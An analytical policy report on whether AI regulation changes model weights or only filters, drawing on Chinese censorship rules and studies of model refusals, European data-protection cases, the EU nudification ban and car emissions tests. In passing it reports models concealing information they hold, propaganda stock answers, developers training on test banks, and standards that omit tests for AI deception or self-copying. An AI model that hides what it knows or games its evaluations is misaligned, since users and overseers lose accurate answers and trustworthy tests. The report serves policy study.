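1. Do rules reach the weights, or do developers stop at filters? Chinese models with public weights offer a test.
2. When a rule is expensive, do developers change the model or withhold it? Europe's data protection law has already forced that choice.
3. Do companies that pass a test also achieve what the test was for? Carmakers have decades of experience with fixed tests.
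4. Who can correct a fault more effectively, the model maker or the application builder?
5. Does the threat of a lawsuit change training, or mainly produce warnings and filters?
6. Do companies redesign or retrain their products after reporting incidents, or do the reports pile up?
7. Can a government change a model's values through the terms on which it buys, and do other customers then get the changed model?
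8. Do rules at release affect what developers do during training and internal deployment, or do they come too late?

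## Does the pressure reach the weights or stop at filters? Evidence from China

In China, before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, it must convince the internet regulator that the chatbot will avoid certain subjects. Few customers would pay extra for a model that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, so commercial motives explain less of the model's behavior here than they would under a rule about medicine doses. Several Chinese developers also publish their weights, so researchers can test the models without the company's filters.

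### How a chatbot reaches the public

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, summarise the requirements. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity. Companies must use lawful training data, and must prevent illegal content by screening for it and retraining their models. Before release, any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can fine companies or shut them down. By the CAC's count, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

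Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence or only a registration. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced together the procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the company makes a second and much harder filing. It hands over its own safety assessment, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
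3. The company gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, and officials or their contractors try out the model.
4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The CAC publishes the successful filings, and it seems to stay in touch with companies after release.

One of the lawyers said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But the service stays offline until officials are satisfied, so the filing is in effect a licence. The fourth step also gives the CAC direct influence on post-training, because officials can send a model back for more fine-tuning without knowing how the company originally trained it.

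### What the safety standard demands

The Interim Measures are vague, so companies rely on a technical standard for the details. The committee TC260 wrote the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025). The government issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise explains that such a standard is legally only a recommendation but may become binding in practice.

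Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subverting state power to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, apply only to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

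| Requirement | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Check every data source before and after collection, and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Training data |
| Filter all training data, then check samples. At least 96 per cent must pass a check by people, and 98 per cent an automated check | Training data |
| Train and examine the annotators who label data, give labelling and reviewing to different people, and review every safety example | Mostly post-training |
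| Treat the safety of the model's answers as a main measure of quality during training | Training |
| Keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be free of them | The model's answers |
| Refuse at least 95 per cent of sampled questions that the model should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer | The model's answers |
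| Scan what users type, and suspend those who keep entering banned content | Filters and accounts |

The refusal rates in the table come from the 2024 document. The questions a model must answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

The first four requirements apply directly to training. The national standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples. It also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model before retesting it, which comes close to recommending that developers train models to pass the test. When a company finds a problem after release, it is supposed to correct the model with more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A companion standard covers the data for pretraining and fine-tuning. Its draft, which Georgetown University's CSET translated as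 *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so in principle a company can't pass by filtering. But companies run the standard's tests themselves, and an official with a test account presumably sees the finished service, filters included. Even so, provincial offices often want better scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells help with compliance and is cited in Bit Wise. NetEase recommends a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

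The rules on training data are harder to enforce. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that officials struggle to check where data came from, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use forbidden data and hide it. Alibaba has openly asked for looser control of training data, with more of the restrictions placed on output.

The CAC's account of its 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, describes changes to both training data and filters. The developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote strict rules for collecting web pages. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, improved the software that recognises and blocks political and pornographic content. The CAC had an incentive to present its campaign as a success, but the account at least suggests that officials accept better filters as well as cleaner training data.

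### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). They tested most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. They drew their 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they managed fewer with Ernie Bot.

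When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some gave false ones. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

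Pan and Xu found that the models refused less in English than in Chinese, but that this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that training on Chinese text, which censors have already cleaned, doesn't fully explain why Chinese models refuse more. If it did, they should refuse much less when someone asks in English.

Chinese models might also be weaker in general, or their makers might be serving customers with different tastes. To test this, Pan and Xu picked out 30 of the questions about less sensitive subjects, which people in China can look up on a censored search engine, such as Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If the Chinese models were simply less able or more reserved, they should have refused these questions too, but the gap between Chinese and American models shrank. Across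 the whole set, Baichuan refused most often on democracy movements and seldom on leaders, policies and historical events, and the other Chinese models followed a similar pattern. That is roughly what one would expect if the developers had followed the censors' priorities.

ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is a weak before-and-after comparison because it rests on one earlier model, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness. The Measures also can't explain why ChatGLM refused more often than any of the American models. Chinese companies were already censoring their websites under older rules.

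Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study was observational, and it showed only that the other explanations don't account for the whole gap. They also queried the models through APIs, so they can't tell how many of the refusals came from the weights.

### Running the models without the company

*R1dacted* gives more direct evidence about the weights, because it tests a version of DeepSeek's R1 that anyone can download. The researchers collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model on subjects censored in China. They discarded any that other companies' models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. That total doesn't show how often R1 censors, because it leaves out the questions R1 answered. A better measure comes from a second test, in which the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive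 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than nine in ten on 86.

R1 rarely refused openly, so a study that counts only refusals would miss most of the 10,030 cases. In 97 per cent of them, R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China, without the written reasoning it normally produces first. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

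The researchers ran the downloaded model without a company filter, so this censorship must be in R1's weights. It probably got there in post-training. DeepSeek made R1 using an earlier general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, which censored only about 13 per cent of the same questions when the researchers ran it on Microsoft's servers. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had selected questions that R1 censored. But if the censorship had come from pretraining on a censored internet, V3 should have censored far more of the questions.

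By contrast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model with public weights, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. Alibaba apparently put most of the restriction in the service and left the weights largely alone, which fits its request for controls on output instead of training data.

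A company can also both filter a model's output and change its weights. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 through DeepSeek's own servers to comment on 646 subjects that Chinese authorities had censored. Four requests returned an error message and eight returned a blank response, which suggests a filter. In another 72 cases, R1's written reasoning mentioned the subject but its final answer contained none of the subject's keywords, which shows that R1 had some information about the subject and left it out.

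Even a restriction in a model's weights doesn't necessarily pass to models trained on its output. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with R1, and *R1dacted* found that they censored at most 0.3 per cent of the questions. This seems to contradict the research mentioned earlier, in which R1's political refusals did pass to smaller models. Both results make sense if the transfer depends on which examples the developer uses. In an experiment in *R1dacted*, a small Alibaba model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell.

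Thirty training examples cost almost nothing, so the expense of retraining is not a reason for companies to filter instead under this kind of rule. A company already doing post-training may spend less by adding examples on a banned subject than by running a filter on every conversation.

### The models of 2026

The Chinese models in these studies are now old. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in July 2026 for *InfoOps Bench*, a study of whether AI models will help spread state propaganda. As a control, they asked each model to write social media posts about 50 ordinary political facts, such as Finland joining NATO. They then did the same with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. They used four wordings for each claim and counted how often a model wrote the post without toning it down.

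| Model | Ordinary facts (%) | Claims critical of China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70 | 83 |

Quelle and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from training and how much from filters, but their results offer some clues. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 requests for posts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Kimi K3 wrote only about a third of the other 145 posts, compared with 88 per cent for ordinary facts, so the filter accounts for only part of the drop. The researchers reported no such blocks for DeepSeek, and its two models differ by 23 points, whereas a shared filter would probably have treated them alike. Some of DeepSeek's restriction is therefore probably still in the weights,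 as it was with R1.

GLM 5.2 was about as willing to criticise China as some Western models. Its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), also made ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's study. ChatGLM's low refusal rate in 2023 may therefore have had more to do with its developer than its release date, which weakens the one piece of evidence about timing.

Comparisons over time are also harder to interpret because a hosted model can change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked DeepSeek's service to repeat material from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan, and got different responses in February and April 2025 (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). An outsider can't tell whether DeepSeek had changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

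### What else could explain the censorship

Chinese state media can influence a model even if no regulator sees the model. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports on a study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state media in a public training dataset. They also trained Llama 2, whose original training data included little or none of this material, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Its answers became more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 per cent of the time. American models have evidently absorbed some of this material as well. When the researchers compared each model's answers in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus.

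State media in training data could explain a good deal of a model's tone, but it explains refusals poorly. GPT-4o gave Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese but refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. QwQ-32B was presumably trained on much the same Chinese internet text as R1, yet it answered nearly everything. Missing text better explains some of the false answers. A model trained on almost no text about Liu Xiaobo may invent something, as models do with any obscure person.

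Developers may also be cautious by choice. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board on ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests to criticise governments that restrict speech, and 14 per cent of requests to criticise those of freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which needed no Chinese licence, refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, once on the grounds that such criticism could be illegal in China.

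Caution of this kind can't explain the whole pattern either, since the American models in Pan and Xu's study hardly refused anything. In China, caution is also hard to separate from the law, because a company that faces vague rules and a regulator that can close it down will sensibly refuse more than the rules require. For example, officials probably never asked DeepSeek to refuse travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, but it refused when Pan and Xu asked, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

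### How far the licence moved training

The evidence that pressure reaches the weights is strongest for post-training. R1's censorship is in its weights, V3 showed much less of it, and commercial motives don't explain its political pattern well. Legal pressure very probably caused it. It is much less certain whether that pressure came from the licence or from China's wider system of censorship, because no developer faces one without the other. A Chinese company might have trained its model to avoid discussing Tiananmen even if the law had required no licence and only threatened punishment after release.

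The evidence on pretraining is mostly written requirements and the CAC's account of Baichuan. The models' behaviour suggests that the data checks had limited effects. *R1dacted* found no sign of censorship when R1 was asked to summarise or translate articles on banned subjects, and QwQ-32B could discuss nearly all of those subjects. Neither result would be likely if the developers had thoroughly removed them from the training data.

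DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are both listed among the organisations that drafted the Standardization Administration of China's standard, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the differences between companies. A likelier reason is that a company can get a licence by either splitting its product or changing it, the two options in the earlier cost example. Alibaba split its product, and if officials judge the finished service, it can satisfy them with a strict website and publish a more open model for everyone else. That may also suit application builders abroad, who have no use for Chinese political restrictions. DeepSeek could avoid maintaining two kinds of behaviour by changing the product itself and training one model for all its users, but people who download R1 in other countries then get the censorship too.

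The officials may also differ. Bit Wise's sources described the procedure as poorly formalised and constantly changing, so one company's experience could be a bad guide to another's. TC260's 2024 document also gave model makers a reason to put compliance into the weights, because it required companies that build on someone else's model to use a filed one. According to Bit Wise, the draft national standard dropped that requirement.

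### Why a banned subject is easier than honesty

A developer can check answers about Tiananmen thousands of times during training because each check takes only seconds. Writing training examples is also easy, since one stock reply will do for almost any question on the subject. In the *R1dacted* experiment, training on ten identical refusals about Taiwan produced censorship on 98.5 per cent of the test questions, compared with 82 per cent after training on ten of R1's own censored answers chosen at random.

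Honesty is harder to check, because an inspector has to know the truth and also something about what the model has learnt. The national standard reflects this difficulty. It sets a numerical pass mark for the 31 risks, but for accuracy it requires only that companies use technical measures to improve it, and assessors check whether those measures exist. Meeting the content rules can also conflict with honesty. A model that has learnt to recite a statement about Taiwan has learnt to avoid the question, and if it knows more than it writes, the training has made it less honest. American officials who want politically neutral models have a similar difficulty measuring neutrality, because people disagree about what a neutral answer is.

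Safe conduct in new situations is harder still, because nobody can list the situations beforehand. Even R1's censorship, which needed only a list of subjects, carried over unevenly between languages. When the team translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. Censorship could also spread too far, as when adding more censored examples about Taiwan made the small Alibaba model censor other subjects and answer some science questions without reasoning first.

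TC260's 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for any of these behaviors. Bit Wise found that the draft national standard left this passage out. None of the three behaviors is among the 31 risks in the final version, so a developer can meet every numerical target in the standard without finding out whether its model deceives people.

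## Will a developer change the model or withhold it? Evidence from data protection

European data protection law can keep a chatbot off the market because of how its developer trained it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Collecting people's posts to train a model counts as a use. The law also covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people there, so a developer may be unable to run a model in Rome because of how it trained the model in Iowa.

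This makes the GDPR a close test of whether conditions on deployment can change training. A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating somebody's address doesn't give the developer a legal ground for having collected it. Developers therefore find it harder than usual to comply without changing their training data, though they can still withhold their models from Europe.

### When unlawful training affects a finished model

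No developer can ask everyone on the internet for consent, so most rely on a legal ground called "legitimate interest". To use it, a developer must have a lawful and clearly stated purpose and must need the data for it, and people's rights must not outweigh the developer's interest.

In September 2024 the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in Europe, asked what should happen to a model if its developer had no valid ground for training it. The question went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators and had to answer. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) begins with whether a model contains personal data. A model can reproduce text from its training data, even though its weights aren't a list of names and addresses. The EDPB counts a model as anonymous only if there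 is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident.

The EDPB then takes three situations:

1. A company trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the same company runs it. Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
2. A different company runs the model. It should have checked how the developer obtained the data, and in particular whether a regulator or court had already found a violation.
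3. The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, although regulators can still act against the original training.

Regulators can impose a fine or a temporary halt. They can also order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset and, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. When deciding whether deletion would be proportionate, they may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

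On paper, then, the GDPR can reach back to pretraining. But the EDPB counts milder measures in developers' favor when it weighs their interests against other people's. Some of these change the training data, such as replacing real names with fake ones or skipping websites that carry particular risks. Others, including output filters, leave the model unchanged. The EDPB describes its list as non-prescriptive, so a developer can't tell in advance which combination will be enough.

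### ChatGPT's month away from Italy

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted long before this guidance existed. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected to the breach, the lack of a legal ground for training on that data, and the lack of any check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April.

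To return to Italy, OpenAI publicly explained how it used personal data in training. It added a form that let Europeans object to this use, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and it asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI announced no retrained model, and four weeks would have been very little time to produce one. The objection form and the new setting could affect later models, but only to the extent that people used them.

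The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. It also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about AI training.

A Rome court suspended the decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land reports that the judge ruled that Italy had no power to decide the case, which left open whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. The block had produced changes within a month, while the fine took more than a year and a half to impose and was then annulled. That fits the earlier cost example, in which losing a large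 market was a much bigger threat than a fine.

### Europeans' posts on Facebook and X

Meta and X could separate European data from the rest much more easily than OpenAI could, because they knew which accounts were European.

In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, and Meta paused the plan in June at the Irish regulator's request. When Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, it said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data from its own services. Data protection law therefore changed Meta's training data, at least for a time.

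Meta began using the posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. By then, according to the Irish regulator, Meta had written clearer notices, given people more warning and made its objection form easier to use. It had also adopted measures to remove identifying details and to filter both the training data and the model's output. Under the final arrangement, most of the posts remained available for training unless large numbers of people objected.

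X had already used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, from 7 May to 1 August 2024, under a setting that allowed this by default. The Irish regulator took X to court in August. X suspended its use of the posts and in September agreed to make the suspension permanent. The agreement covered the data, but X did not announce that it had retrained or deleted any version of Grok already trained on the posts. The regulator's questions to the EDPB, sent on the day the court case ended, addressed this gap. The regulator opened a further inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

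### Europe rewrites the rule

European governments now want to settle the question of legal grounds largely in developers' favour. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amending the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. People would keep their right to object.

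In noyb's *AI* (2026), the campaigner Max Schrems called this "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the change would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat duties companies already have. KIberblick instead reads the text as still requiring a company that relies on legitimate interest to weigh that interest against people's rights. This reading seems closer to the wording, but regulators would probably find it harder to reject a ground that the law specifically mentions for AI.

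Under the Council's version of the proposal, a company that finds sensitive information, such as health data, in its training set must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must instead keep the information out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A developer that couldn't remove a person's diagnosis from a trained model could therefore comply by using a filter to block it.

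None of this is law yet. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that a draft from May had dropped the clause on AI training. Negotiations on a final text must wait for the European Parliament, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and Parliament probably won't settle its position until February 2027. A developer choosing training data this winter has to guess which rules will apply when it releases the model.

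### Products that came late or not at all

This kind of uncertainty gives companies a reason to wait. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, when the Irish regulator complained that it had received too little information. Google launched it a month later with more explanation and more user controls.

Meta withheld a model for longer. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When the models appeared that September, their licence excluded companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that other companies had built with them. Meta released its text-only models in Europe as usual, and it released the multimodal ones elsewhere without changing them for European law.

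Meta was also campaigning for looser rules at the time, which is a reason for some caution about its explanation. Not every delay comes from data protection law. Apple blamed EU competition law when it held back its AI features in 2024. The study of 375 language models mentioned earlier suggests that developers sometimes respond to rules by withholding a model, but usually don't.

### Orders to delete a model

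In the United States, the FTC has repeatedly made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and some of the pictures. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms it had built on data from a weight-loss app that had collected children's information without their parents' permission. The home-camera company Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted similar terms in 2023.

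The FTC imposed such terms in roughly ten cases between 2019 and 2024, depending on how one counts orders about location data and browsing histories. Most were settlements, so courts had little chance to decide how far this power extends. None concerned a large general-purpose language model.

Deletion takes away the benefit of the unlawful data, which a company can keep if it only pays a fine. It also makes the history of the training set matter after release. But a remedy this rare may not deter a large developer. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train and has a one in a hundred chance of deletion. Excluding lost sales, the expected loss is $5 million, which wouldn't pay for much licensed data. Regulators may also hesitate to order the deletion of a model that millions of people use, and the EDPB's proportionality requirement gives them a reason to choose a milder remedy.

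### What other companies did when the GDPR arrived

Economists have measured the GDPR's effects on thousands of ordinary companies, which gives a broader view than a few disputes with famous ones.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how apps enter the market and how people choose them, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumers' benefits from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so some of the missing ones would probably have become popular.

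The study relies mainly on timing because nearly every app in the store was available to Europeans, leaving no obvious group unaffected by the law. Other changes in the store during 2018 might explain some of the exits. Still, the results suggest that many developers with little to gain from staying preferred to leave, as in the earlier cost example.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. European firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent and their computing by 15 per cent relative to the American firms. The paper estimates that the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data. These companies weren't training frontier models, but the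 study shows that data protection law can change what firms keep and process, as well as what they write in their privacy policies.

The effect may fade if companies stop expecting enforcement. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to roughly its earlier level.

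### The ban on "nudification"

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Unlike the GDPR, which mostly governs the data that goes into a model, this rule governs the model's output.

The scandal behind it involved Grok, which researchers had found producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, as Nolan (2026) reported in January. On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot, this first restriction blocked free users only when they replied publicly to the Grok account, and they could still edit images on X's website and in its app.

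A few days later the company announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked all users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal, DW reported. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images the next day, despite a promise to restrict editing to subscribers.

These responses restricted access or filtered requests. The country block was almost certainly implemented outside the model's weights, since users elsewhere could still use the same model. xAI may also have changed the model's training, but it didn't announce this. Its measures came months before the EU adopted the ban, so they are evidence of how a company responds to public anger and existing laws.

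*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which bars providers from offering a system intended to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks the law if its system's "design, training, architecture" or other features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for a large company.

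The maker of an app built for undressing people can't satisfy the first part by adding a filter, and must withdraw the app from Europe or turn it into something else. The maker of a general image generator has more options. The law's introductory notes, published on EUR-Lex, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and limits on use. They also make clear that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, so a company that runs its own service can probably comply by using a good enough filter.

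Developers that publish their weights can't rely on filters in the same way. The ban takes account of circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification", which gives these developers a stronger reason to change the training data. Stability AI removed most sexually explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, without any such law. Users complained that the model was worse at drawing people, and the company loosened its data filter in the next version, about two weeks later. A legal ban could make it harder for a developer to loosen its data filter in response to such complaints.

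The ban is only days old, and there is little public evidence that anyone has retrained a model because of it. Enforcement may be uneven. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

### Different data, much the same behaviour

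| Case | What the company did | Level of response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Left for four weeks, then added notices, an objection form and an age check | Withhold, then mostly document |
| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Waited a month, then added explanation and user controls | Withhold, then document |
| Meta's use of posts, 2024–25 | Left out Europeans' posts for eleven months, then used them with notices, an objection form and filters | Change training data, then mostly document and filter |
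| X's use of posts, 2024 | Agreed to stop using one batch of posts | Change training data |
| Multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Excluded EU companies from the licence | Withhold |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Limited access, blocked some edits and blocked some countries | Withhold and filter |

Meta and X changed their training data when a regulator intervened before or during training and the companies could identify the disputed posts as a batch. Neither condition held for OpenAI in 2023. It had already trained its models, and a page copied from the web doesn't usually show whether the people it mentions live in Europe. OpenAI could return to Italy much more easily by adding notices and objection forms than by finding those people and training again. A regulator that wants a developer to change its training data therefore has the best chance if it acts early and names a source that the developer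 can leave out.

Even where developers changed their training data, there is no sign that they changed what they reward their models for doing. Leaving out European posts might make a model worse at Italian slang, but it wouldn't make it more honest or more willing to follow its developer's instructions.

Developers can use alignment training to protect privacy by teaching a model to refuse requests for private information about people. OpenAI described such training in its technical report on GPT-4, which it published two weeks before the Garante's order. The Italian case therefore can't have caused that training, though years of data protection law may have encouraged it.

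The part of the GDPR closest to an honesty rule is its requirement that personal data be accurate. In April 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about that person.

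## Do developers meet the purpose of a test or only the test? Evidence from cars

A government can't follow every car to measure its pollution, so it tests a few in a laboratory and assumes that the others will do as well on the road. A regulator that puts 500 questions to a chatbot makes much the same assumption about later conversations. Carmakers have faced emissions tests for more than fifty years. They have built far cleaner cars to pass them, but Volkswagen wrote software to cheat on them. In crash tests, some carmakers have strengthened only the corner of the car that the test would hit.

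### Limits that no carmaker could meet

When the US Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, carmakers did not know how to comply with it. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 cars. By 1976, they also had to emit 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. *Milestones*, a chronology by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

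Lawmakers knew the technology did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade body for makers of emission controls. Most thought only a binding requirement would produce it. Senator John Sherman Cooper said in an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record that without fixed standards "you won't get the maximum effort on the part of the companies".

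Most carmakers were counting on the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe in which metals such as platinum help turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. They doubted they could install it in time. Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes General Motors vice president Earnest Starkman telling Congress that putting converters on all 1975 models might cause a "complete stoppage of the entire production".

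The Act let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) records that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and International Harvester all applied. The agency refused at first, but a federal appeals court made it reconsider, and in April 1973 it granted the suspension and set weaker interim limits. The companies were still dissatisfied. Time reported that General Motors' chairman was "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II would look for legal and political ways to soften both sets of limits.

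The interim limits were still strict enough that carmakers fitted converters to most 1975 cars sold in the United States. General Motors fitted them to nearly its whole range, and production did not stop. However, the government kept delaying the final limits. By March 1975 the EPA was considering another one-year suspension, this time of limits due in 1977, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). Congress rewrote the timetable in 1977. Carmakers met the original hydrocarbon limit about five years late, and the original limit on nitrogen oxides did not apply until the mid-1990s.

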